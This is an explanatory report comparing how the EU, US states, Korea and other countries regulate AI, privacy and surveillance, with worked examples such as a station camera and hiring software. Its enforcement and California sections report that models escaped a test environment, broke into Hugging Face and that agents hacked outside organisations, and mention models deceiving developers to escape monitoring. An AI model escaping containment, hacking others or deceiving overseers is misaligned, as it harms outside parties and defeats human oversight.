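# How countries differ in regulating AI, privacy and surveillance, and how this affects which systems are deployed where

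## The basic terms, and two questions to ask of any country's rules

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the law and official policy that governments use to control how organisations build, sell and use AI. It overlaps with two older fields: data protection law, which covers what organisations may do with information about people, and surveillance law, which covers when the state may watch the people it governs. The European Union has one AI statute for all industries. The United States has no federal equivalent, and China has a series of binding rules for particular technologies. Governments also differ in how tightly they restrict their own police and intelligence services, and those with strict rules for companies do not always have strict rules for these services. How far these differences determine which AI products and surveillance systems appear in each country is an empirical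 question.

### The terms, applied to one camera

A railway station might have a camera above its entrance, connected to software that recognises faces. The software finds a face in the picture and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that records the face's geometry. It then compares that template with one or more stored templates and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

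*Article 3*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the EU's 2024 AI Act, defines 68 terms, which include most of the legal vocabulary for such a camera. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers the face-matching software, which takes in pixels and predicts whether two pictures show the same person, but not a camera that only records, because it infers nothing.

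A *general-purpose AI model* can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and developers can build it into many products. The usual example is a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot. The face matcher does only one job, so it does not qualify. But if the railway company added a language model that wrote up each alert as a report, the product would contain a general-purpose model, and the firm that made that model would have its own duties under the Act.

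The *provider* develops a system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. At the station, the software firm is the provider and the railway company is the deployer. A public body can be either, and a police force that writes and runs its own matching software is both. A householder with a face-recognising doorbell is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

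The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, defines *personal data* in *CHAPTER I General provisions* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Data without a name counts if it points to someone even indirectly, for example through a number, a location trace or an online identifier. The station's footage can therefore be personal data before any software analyses it. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the *controller*. The railway company would normally be both a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act, and would have duties under each law for the same camera.

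EU lawmakers are considering amendments to the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments announced their common position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They then still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

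*Biometric data* are machine-readable measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as face geometry, gait or voice. Under the EU's GDPR, these measurements are biometric data only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The definition in the EU's AI Act lacks that condition, so it can also cover face measurements that software uses to guess someone's mood without identifying them.

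The most important distinction for surveillance is between *verification* and *identification*. Verification checks whether people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares an unknown face with a whole database to find out whose it is. For example, face recognition software might wrongly match two different people once in every million comparisons. At a passport gate, where the software compares each traveller with a single photograph, an impostor would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. At a station entrance, the same software might compare 50,000 passengers a day with a watchlist (the set of faces against which a live system compares passers-by) of 10,000 people. That would make 500 million comparisons and produce about 500 false alerts. These numbers are invented, but in any system that searches a list, false matches increase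 with the number of comparisons.

EU lawmakers distinguish verification from identification for a different reason. In *Recital 17* of the AI Act's preamble, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they say that verification probably has a minor effect on fundamental rights, whereas *remote biometric identification* can process the faces of many people who take no active part. Remote identification is *real-time* when capture, comparison and result follow one another without significant delay, and *retrospective* when the operator searches older recordings. The lawmakers expressly state that adding a short pause does not make a live system retrospective.

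### The kinds of law that reach the camera

Several bodies of law can apply to the station camera simultaneously:

- A general AI statute controls which AI systems anyone may sell or use, and on what conditions, whatever the industry.
- Sector rules control AI within one field, such as transport, medicine, banking or employment.
- Data protection law controls whether an organisation may collect footage and templates, for what purpose, and what it may then do with them.
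- Surveillance and police law controls when the state may watch, search or demand records, and who has to authorise it.
- Procurement terms control what a public body requires of a supplier before it buys.

Statutes, voluntary guidance and procurement terms are poor substitutes for one another. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare the policies of seven countries and the EU and warn against judging a country by its best-known document. A statute can create a duty and leave the details to later rules. Voluntary guidance can be far more detailed than a statute but carry no penalty for companies that ignore it. Procurement terms apply only to firms that want to sell to the state, but the state may be most of the market for a maker of police cameras.

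### What may companies do, and what may the state do?

Two questions help to sort countries' rules. What may companies do with people's data and with AI? And what may the state do? A country can be strict with companies and permissive with the state, or the reverse, because legislators usually settle the two questions in different laws, at different times and under different pressures.

Sometimes the split falls within a single statute. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under Recital 24, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, regardless of whether a public or a private body carries it out. If the police use the station camera to find a wanted robber, the Act applies. It does not apply if an intelligence service, or a private contractor working for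 it, uses the same camera to find foreign agents. Police hunting a terrorist cell could describe their work as either public security or national security, and a contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, expects this overlap to create legal uncertainty.

The GDPR's definition of a "recipient" of personal data excludes public authorities that obtain the data in a particular inquiry under EU or national law. So a detective who lawfully requests the railway company's footage is not a recipient, although the company's ordinary business partners are. Public authorities must still follow the data protection rules that apply to their own work.

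Whole countries can look contradictory for the same reason. China has had a Personal Information Protection Law since November 2021, which Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, calls "rather tough-minded". The same government uses the internet to control and monitor its citizens, often with the help of Chinese technology companies. The EU's rules for companies are among the best known in the world, yet the governments of Greece, Hungary and Spain, all EU members, have used spyware extensively against political opponents.

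The United States is a harder case. On the company question, it is plainly looser than the EU because it has no comprehensive national privacy law for companies. On the state question, Huq relies on the legal scholars David Cole and Federico Fabbrini, who judged in 2016 that the EU and the US had roughly comparable constitutional and statutory protections against unwarranted government surveillance. They were comparing legal mechanisms, however. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had revealed extensive American intelligence operations, often conducted with technology companies' help.

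The labels "privacy-oriented" and "surveillance-oriented" therefore mean little unless one knows whether they describe a country's rules for companies, the powers of its state, or both. If a parliament bans shops from scanning customers' faces but lets the police scan everyone on the pavement outside, both labels fit the country, each because of a different law. The two questions are also connected in practice, because a state can often demand or buy the data that companies have collected. Loose rules for companies may thus extend the state's reach without any change to police law.

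### Bradford's three models

The best-known classification of national approaches ignores this division and sorts governments by their guiding idea. It comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, whose book *Digital Empires* appeared in 2023. Bradford, in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay from the same work, describes three models:

- The American model is *market-driven*. It centres on free speech, a free internet and incentives to innovate, and it gives government a limited role.
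- The Chinese model is *state-driven*. The government wants technological dominance together with social harmony and control over its citizens' communications.
- The European model is *rights-driven*. Regulators step in to protect fundamental rights, democratic structures and a fair marketplace.

Bradford adds that each power exports its model differently: the United States through its companies, China through the networks and equipment its firms build abroad, and the EU through regulation that companies and legislators elsewhere adopt, which Bradford named the "Brussels effect". In ProMarket's *Digital Empires* (2024), Bradford notes that the three governments' rules share some features because all three have had to weigh innovation against civil liberties, security and other concerns.

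The main objection is that the models describe governments' stated aims better than their conduct. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues this at length by examining policy rather than official rhetoric. For the US, Huq cites decades of public funding for Silicon Valley and the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which authorised about $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor manufacturing. For the EU, Huq cites weak enforcement. Five years after the GDPR took effect, about 85% of complaints to national authorities were still undecided, according to noyb, a campaign group that has a stake in the figure because it brings many such complaints. A 2021 study by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that the GDPR cut the personal data firms captured by about a tenth, but made the people who remained in the data easier to track. Huq concludes that the contrast between the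 US and the EU is exaggerated and that interests explain more than ideas do, but accepts that the Chinese model is distinct.

The American subsidies are weaker evidence against Bradford's theory than the European enforcement figures. A government can subsidise chip factories and still let companies use personal data almost as they like, so the subsidies undermine the name "market-driven" more than the claim that American rules for companies are light. The enforcement figures, however, concern the rights that give the European model its name. Bradford claims only a central tendency. Huq accepts this but complains that it makes the theory more plausible and harder to test.

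Others take a position between the two. In the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, doctoral researcher Xiaotong Sun reports a similar objection from the scholar Wenlong Li, who stresses the gap between what formal texts say and how they are enforced. Sun finds that from 2025 to early 2026 each government broadly kept to the approach Bradford describes. In the second part of the series, however, Sun finds that all three are concentrating their rules on riskier uses and moving towards labels on AI-generated content.

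Another difficulty is that the labels address the two questions unevenly. "Market-driven" mainly addresses the question about companies and gives little idea of what an American police force may do with the station camera. "State-driven" describes the government's power over both companies and citizens. "Rights-driven" implies limits on both companies and the state, but the spyware cases are a reason to check each separately.

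### Which large jurisdictions have a binding general AI law

A binding general AI law places enforceable duties on the organisations that build or use AI, across industries. The EU and South Korea have laws that meet this definition.

The EU's has already changed. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay to the duties for high-risk systems at 12 or 16 months, depending on the type. (High-risk systems are those the Act allows only if they meet set requirements, because of where people use them.)

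South Korea's AI Basic Act had been in force for six months on 21 July 2026, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (이데일리, 2026). In October, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported that the government was putting guidance ahead of penalties for the act's first year. A month later, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported complaints that nobody could be sure who had which duties.

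Japan is the borderline case: its statute is general, but it has no penalties for private companies.

| Jurisdiction | Binding general AI law? | What is in place | Source and date of status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages | *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 27 July 2026 |
| South Korea | Yes | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 김, 16 November 2026 |
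| Japan | General statute, no penalties for companies | AI Promotion Act of 2025, which works through guidance, information requests and public disclosure | Prabhakar and colleagues, 15 August 2026 |
| China | No single statute | Binding rules for particular technologies, and AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law since 1 January 2026 | University of Turku, early 2026 |
| United States | No, at federal level | Executive orders, the existing powers of federal agencies, and state laws | Prabhakar and colleagues, 15 August 2026 |
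| United Kingdom | No | Existing regulators, each in its own sector | Prabhakar and colleagues, 15 August 2026 |
| India | No | Data protection law and an AI governance structure still taking shape | Prabhakar and colleagues, 15 August 2026 |

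## Rules that sort AI systems by risk: the European Union and countries with similar laws

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI according to what people use it for. A company that makes face-matching software for unlocking phones has almost no duties under the Act, but one whose software picks wanted people out of a crowd must meet a long list of requirements. The Act bans police from using such software live in public, with some exceptions. Makers of general-purpose models cannot foresee every use, so the Act has separate rules for these models that depend on how capable they are.

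### Prohibited practices

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists nine banned practices. Nobody in the EU may sell or use AI to:

- manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways
- exploit people's vulnerabilities
- run social scoring
- predict that an individual will commit a crime
- scrape the internet or CCTV footage for faces to build a recognition database
- read emotions in workplaces or schools
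- sort people by their biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- identify people live in public places for law enforcement
- generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans are limited in scope. The ban on crime prediction covers only forecasts based entirely on profiling or personality traits, and the ban on reading emotions has exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

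The first eight have applied since 2 February 2025. The last has applied only since 2 December 2026, and it had to address a problem that mostly doesn't arise with the others, because an ordinary image generator can produce illegal pictures that its maker never intended. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU therefore made the provider liable if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Those measures can include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material, so a designer who uses a badly protected generator for furniture catalogues does not break it.

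### Two routes into the high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The system must be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law must require an outside body to check the product before sale. The software that controls a surgical robot would normally qualify. Under amendments in force since July 2026, software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone. The amendments also moved machinery out of most of the Act and require the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the separate machinery law.

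The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. A provider can argue that a system on the list is not high-risk because, for example, it does only a narrow clerical task. The provider must then document that reasoning and register the system in an EU database. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

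### Software that screens job applicants, from design to use

Suppose a firm in Lyon sells a supermarket chain software that reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a ranked shortlist. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Annex III classifies AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. A firm that scores people from their CVs is profiling them, so it cannot use the exception for minor tasks. A feature that guessed candidates' emotions from video interviews would be illegal, because the Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban on reading emotions to recruitment.

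Before selling the software, the firm must set up a process for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life. It must use relevant and representative training data, write technical documentation, make the software keep logs, and give customers clear instructions. The design must let a person understand and override the scores, and the software must be accurate and secure enough for the job. The firm must also check for bias. Testing whether the software marks down applicants from an ethnic minority may require data about ethnicity, which the GDPR normally protects very strictly. Under a provision reworked by the July 2026 amendments, the firm may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias.

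**Conformity assessment** is the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. For hiring software, the firm does the check itself, then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the system. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. A hiring tool may therefore get no independent review until a regulator opens an inspection.

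As the deployer, the supermarket must follow the instructions, appoint trained staff with the authority to overrule the ranking, watch for problems and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can ask it to explain the part the software played in the decision. If a city council used the same software to hire librarians, it would also have to assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before starting, a duty that most private employers do not have.

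*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system for certain high-risk systems. A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives €29,300 per system per year. That nearly matches the figure in a 2021 study for the Commission's original impact assessment, so it predates the final law. Both estimates are forecasts, because no provider has had to comply yet. If they are roughly right, a vendor that earns €300,000 a year from one product would spend about a tenth of that on compliance, compared with about 0.1% for a vendor that earns €30 million.

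These duties begin on 2 December 2027, but some systems will be exempt for longer. If the Lyon firm sells its first copy before that date, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives vendors a reason to release early and change little afterwards, although that is hard with software that needs frequent updates. If the customer is a public authority, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

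### Transparency duties

Some AI is risky mainly because people may not realise they are dealing with it. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to put a machine-readable mark in the output. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and tell people when a system is reading their emotions. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the example of a shop that has to put up a notice because its cameras analyse customers' expressions to choose which adverts to show.

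Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code on how to add them. Firms outside the EU have the same duties if they offer their systems in the EU or if someone there uses the output.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could harm people on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must evaluate them,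 reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. All these duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older models have until August 2027.

The Act describes the duties in a few general sentences, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to turn them into specific steps. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The chapter on safety and security is meant only for providers of the most advanced models.

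The Commission's September 2026 list named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the drafters of "overreach" in the rest. The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and the September list did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers.

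Meta refused outright to sign the Code. Euronews (2025) quoted Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, which are binding even though the Code is voluntary.

Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code, which the Commission has accepted as adequate, while Meta has to persuade the regulator that its own methods are as good. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing gives less legal protection than following a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that the EU has requested and published. The law presumes that a provider following such a standard complies, and the regulator has to show otherwise. *AI Act*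 (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Code does not carry this presumption. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Fines and enforcers

The Act sets maximum fines as a sum of money or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% |
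| Breaking the high-risk or transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine under the rules on AI systems is whichever figure is lower. If the Lyon firm has a turnover of €4 million, it could be fined at most €120,000 for breaking the high-risk rules.

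The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026 it has also supervised most systems that companies build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities, which check product safety, supervise nearly everything else. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool that ran on one of its own models, the AI Office would supervise it, but a French authority would supervise a rival tool that the Lyon firm built on the same model.

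The AI Office's powers over model providers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. For AI systems within its remit, the Office can also inspect business premises, copy records, accept binding commitments from companies, and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal questions to model providers on 24 August. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions on systemic risk.

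The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people to use these powers when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. The rules for hiring software depend on those authorities, so how strictly the Act is enforced will probably vary by country at first.

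The first serious test came before the AI Office had much time to prepare. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

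The Act may not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and at least some of the models had not reached it when the incidents happened. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it planned a closed test and that the escape was an accident. The Commission could answer that a test that reaches strangers' computers is a real-world test, whatever the company intended. If the Commission loses that argument, the Act will do little about accidents inside laboratories, where the most capable models spend their first months.

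### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's briefing says lawmakers adopted the regulation on 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record, shows that the Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text of the Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also puts the Parliament's vote in June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Journal on 24 July.

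After these changes the timetable is as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and marking duties for older generators |
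| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus moved dates, added a ban, and weakened the duty of all providers and deployers to train their staff in AI. They must now take measures to support that training but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for companies slightly too big to count as small.

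The official reason for the delay is that the tools for compliance were not ready. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. Without standards or a national authority to ask, the Lyon firm would have to work out for itself how much bias testing is enough. The European Parliament and Council of the EU concluded that these gaps had made compliance a heavier burden than they expected.

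Lawmakers also presented the package as a way to help European companies compete, after the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had criticised the weight of EU regulation in a report on the EU's economy. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy scholar Philip Haynes links the changes to a growing debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness with public protection.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the package's changes are "more cosmetic than real", solving nothing and only giving the EU more time. Her view of the changes is largely correct for hiring software, since the Lyon firm will have to do in 2027 almost everything it would have had to do in 2026. It is less true for makers of machinery, whose AI now comes under a different law.

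Supporters of the delay can argue that the rules are sound but that companies could not reasonably follow them yet. This argument depends on the standards being finished, and the early signs are mixed. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others. The Commission had first proposed to start the rules once the standards were available, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which give companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, the EU would have to enforce the rules without them or postpone a second time.

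The delay also leaves people without some of the protections the Act was supposed to give them. A job applicant rejected by a hiring system in early 2027 can still rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, but not on the Act's requirements for testing, human oversight and explanation.

### South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Brazil

Several other countries have written laws or bills that sort AI by risk, but each has left out some of the parts that make the EU's version strict. The similar design is not proof that EU pressure caused it.

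**South Korea.** The AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its main category, *high-impact AI*, resembles Annex III and covers uses such as hiring, loan decisions, medical care, energy and transport. Providers must tell users when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, manage risks, keep documents and arrange for human supervision. The government can also impose safety duties on the largest models, those above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's.

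The Korean parliament left a list of prohibited practices out of its AI act, and companies have no general duty to have their systems assessed before sale. After an initial guidance period, the maximum fine will be 30 million won, or less than €20,000. The act's duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer services that use it. Korean civil-society groups have objected that an employer who only uses a hiring tool counts as a user and so has none of these duties. In the EU, such an employer would have duties. Much of the Korean act promotes AI through state support for data centres, training data and start-ups.

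**Vietnam.** The National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers must classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology about those that are high or medium risk. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, as in the EU. An earlier draft had a fourth level for unacceptable risk, which the final law replaced with a list of forbidden acts. These include spreading fabricated content that could seriously harm national security or public order, which the EU's list of bans does not cover. Systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance.

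**Kazakhstan.** President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed an AI law in November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. Its bans closely follow the EU's and cover manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and, with exceptions, live biometric identification in public. Using AI to read a person's emotions can be legal in Kazakhstan if they consent, whereas an EU employer cannot rely on a worker's consent. The law also sets three levels of risk and requires AI-generated content to be labelled, but it does not adopt the EU's large system of technical standards and outside assessors.

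**Brazil.** The Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would ban systems of "excessive risk", list high-risk uses that include recruitment, and fine companies up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover for each breach. It would require companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems on people, instead of adopting the EU's product-style checks and CE mark. The bill goes further than the AI Act by letting people contest a high-risk system's decision and request human review, and by making AI developers pay copyright holders for using their work in training. At the end of 2025 the bill was still before the Chamber, and Brazil had no general AI law in force.

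## Countries without a binding general AI law: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India

Most AI-specific rules in the United States come from the states, and since 2025 the federal government has been trying to stop some of them. If the Lyon firm also sells its hiring software to a supermarket chain in Denver, Colorado, it does not have to show the software to any federal agency first, and no federal statute requires it to test, document or register the software. Federal discrimination law still applies, whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado statute will also entitle rejected applicants to an explanation.

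### What the US federal government does

US federal agencies mostly apply older laws to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about an AI product. Congress has also passed a few narrow laws. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, online platforms must remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

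People who think AI has harmed them can sue. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. If the courts ultimately accept that theory, the Lyon firm could be liable in the US for its customers' rejections. But lawsuits come after the harm, and applicants who don't know that software scored them have little reason to sue.

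Presidents can change federal policy quickly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies, but the next president can cancel them just as quickly. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order in January 2025. In April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, the usual complaint about hiring software. The statutes did not change, so private plaintiffs like Mobley can still bring such cases.

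For the most capable models, the administration relies on voluntary agreements. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). In September the White House announced an accord with industry, which the vice president presented as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

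Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges are still voluntary.

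The voluntary system may be stricter in practice than on paper. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, says that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies that want government contracts and goodwill have reason to treat a request as an instruction. But outsiders cannot enforce a request, and the administration can drop it without a vote.

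### State laws: who must do what

Three state laws matter most for the comparison with the EU. California's and New York's cover developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, and Colorado's covers software that helps make important decisions about people.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Colorado: SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Mainly frontier developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers and deployers of software that materially influences decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public services |
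| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, file information with a new state office | Tell people about the software, explain unfavourable decisions, offer correction of data and human review |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $20,000 per violation, under the state's consumer protection law |
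| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

### How California and New York regulate frontier developers

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write their own safety rules and lets the state enforce them. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. The state can also penalise a company for omitting something the law requires, but it cannot reject a framework for being too weak.

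Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, might therefore not have to be reported, just as it may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

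New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, and the legislature enacted those changes in 2026. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

Illinois has since joined the two states with a law of its own. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that a consensus is emerging, in the states and abroad, on making developers publish such frameworks. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is based on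 the same idea.

The EU and California differ much more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million, for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models. In California it would face at most $1 million for each violation. The California law probably works mainly through publicity and the risk that a plaintiff will quote a company's broken promise in court.

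### Colorado's AI Act, its replacement and the lawsuit

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad American law on AI in important decisions. It resembled the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026.

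Colorado's AI law never took effect. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to have the law declared unconstitutional. xAI (2026) pointed out in its complaint that Weiser had joined Polis the year before in asking legislators to delay the law. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to the National Law Review, this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law.

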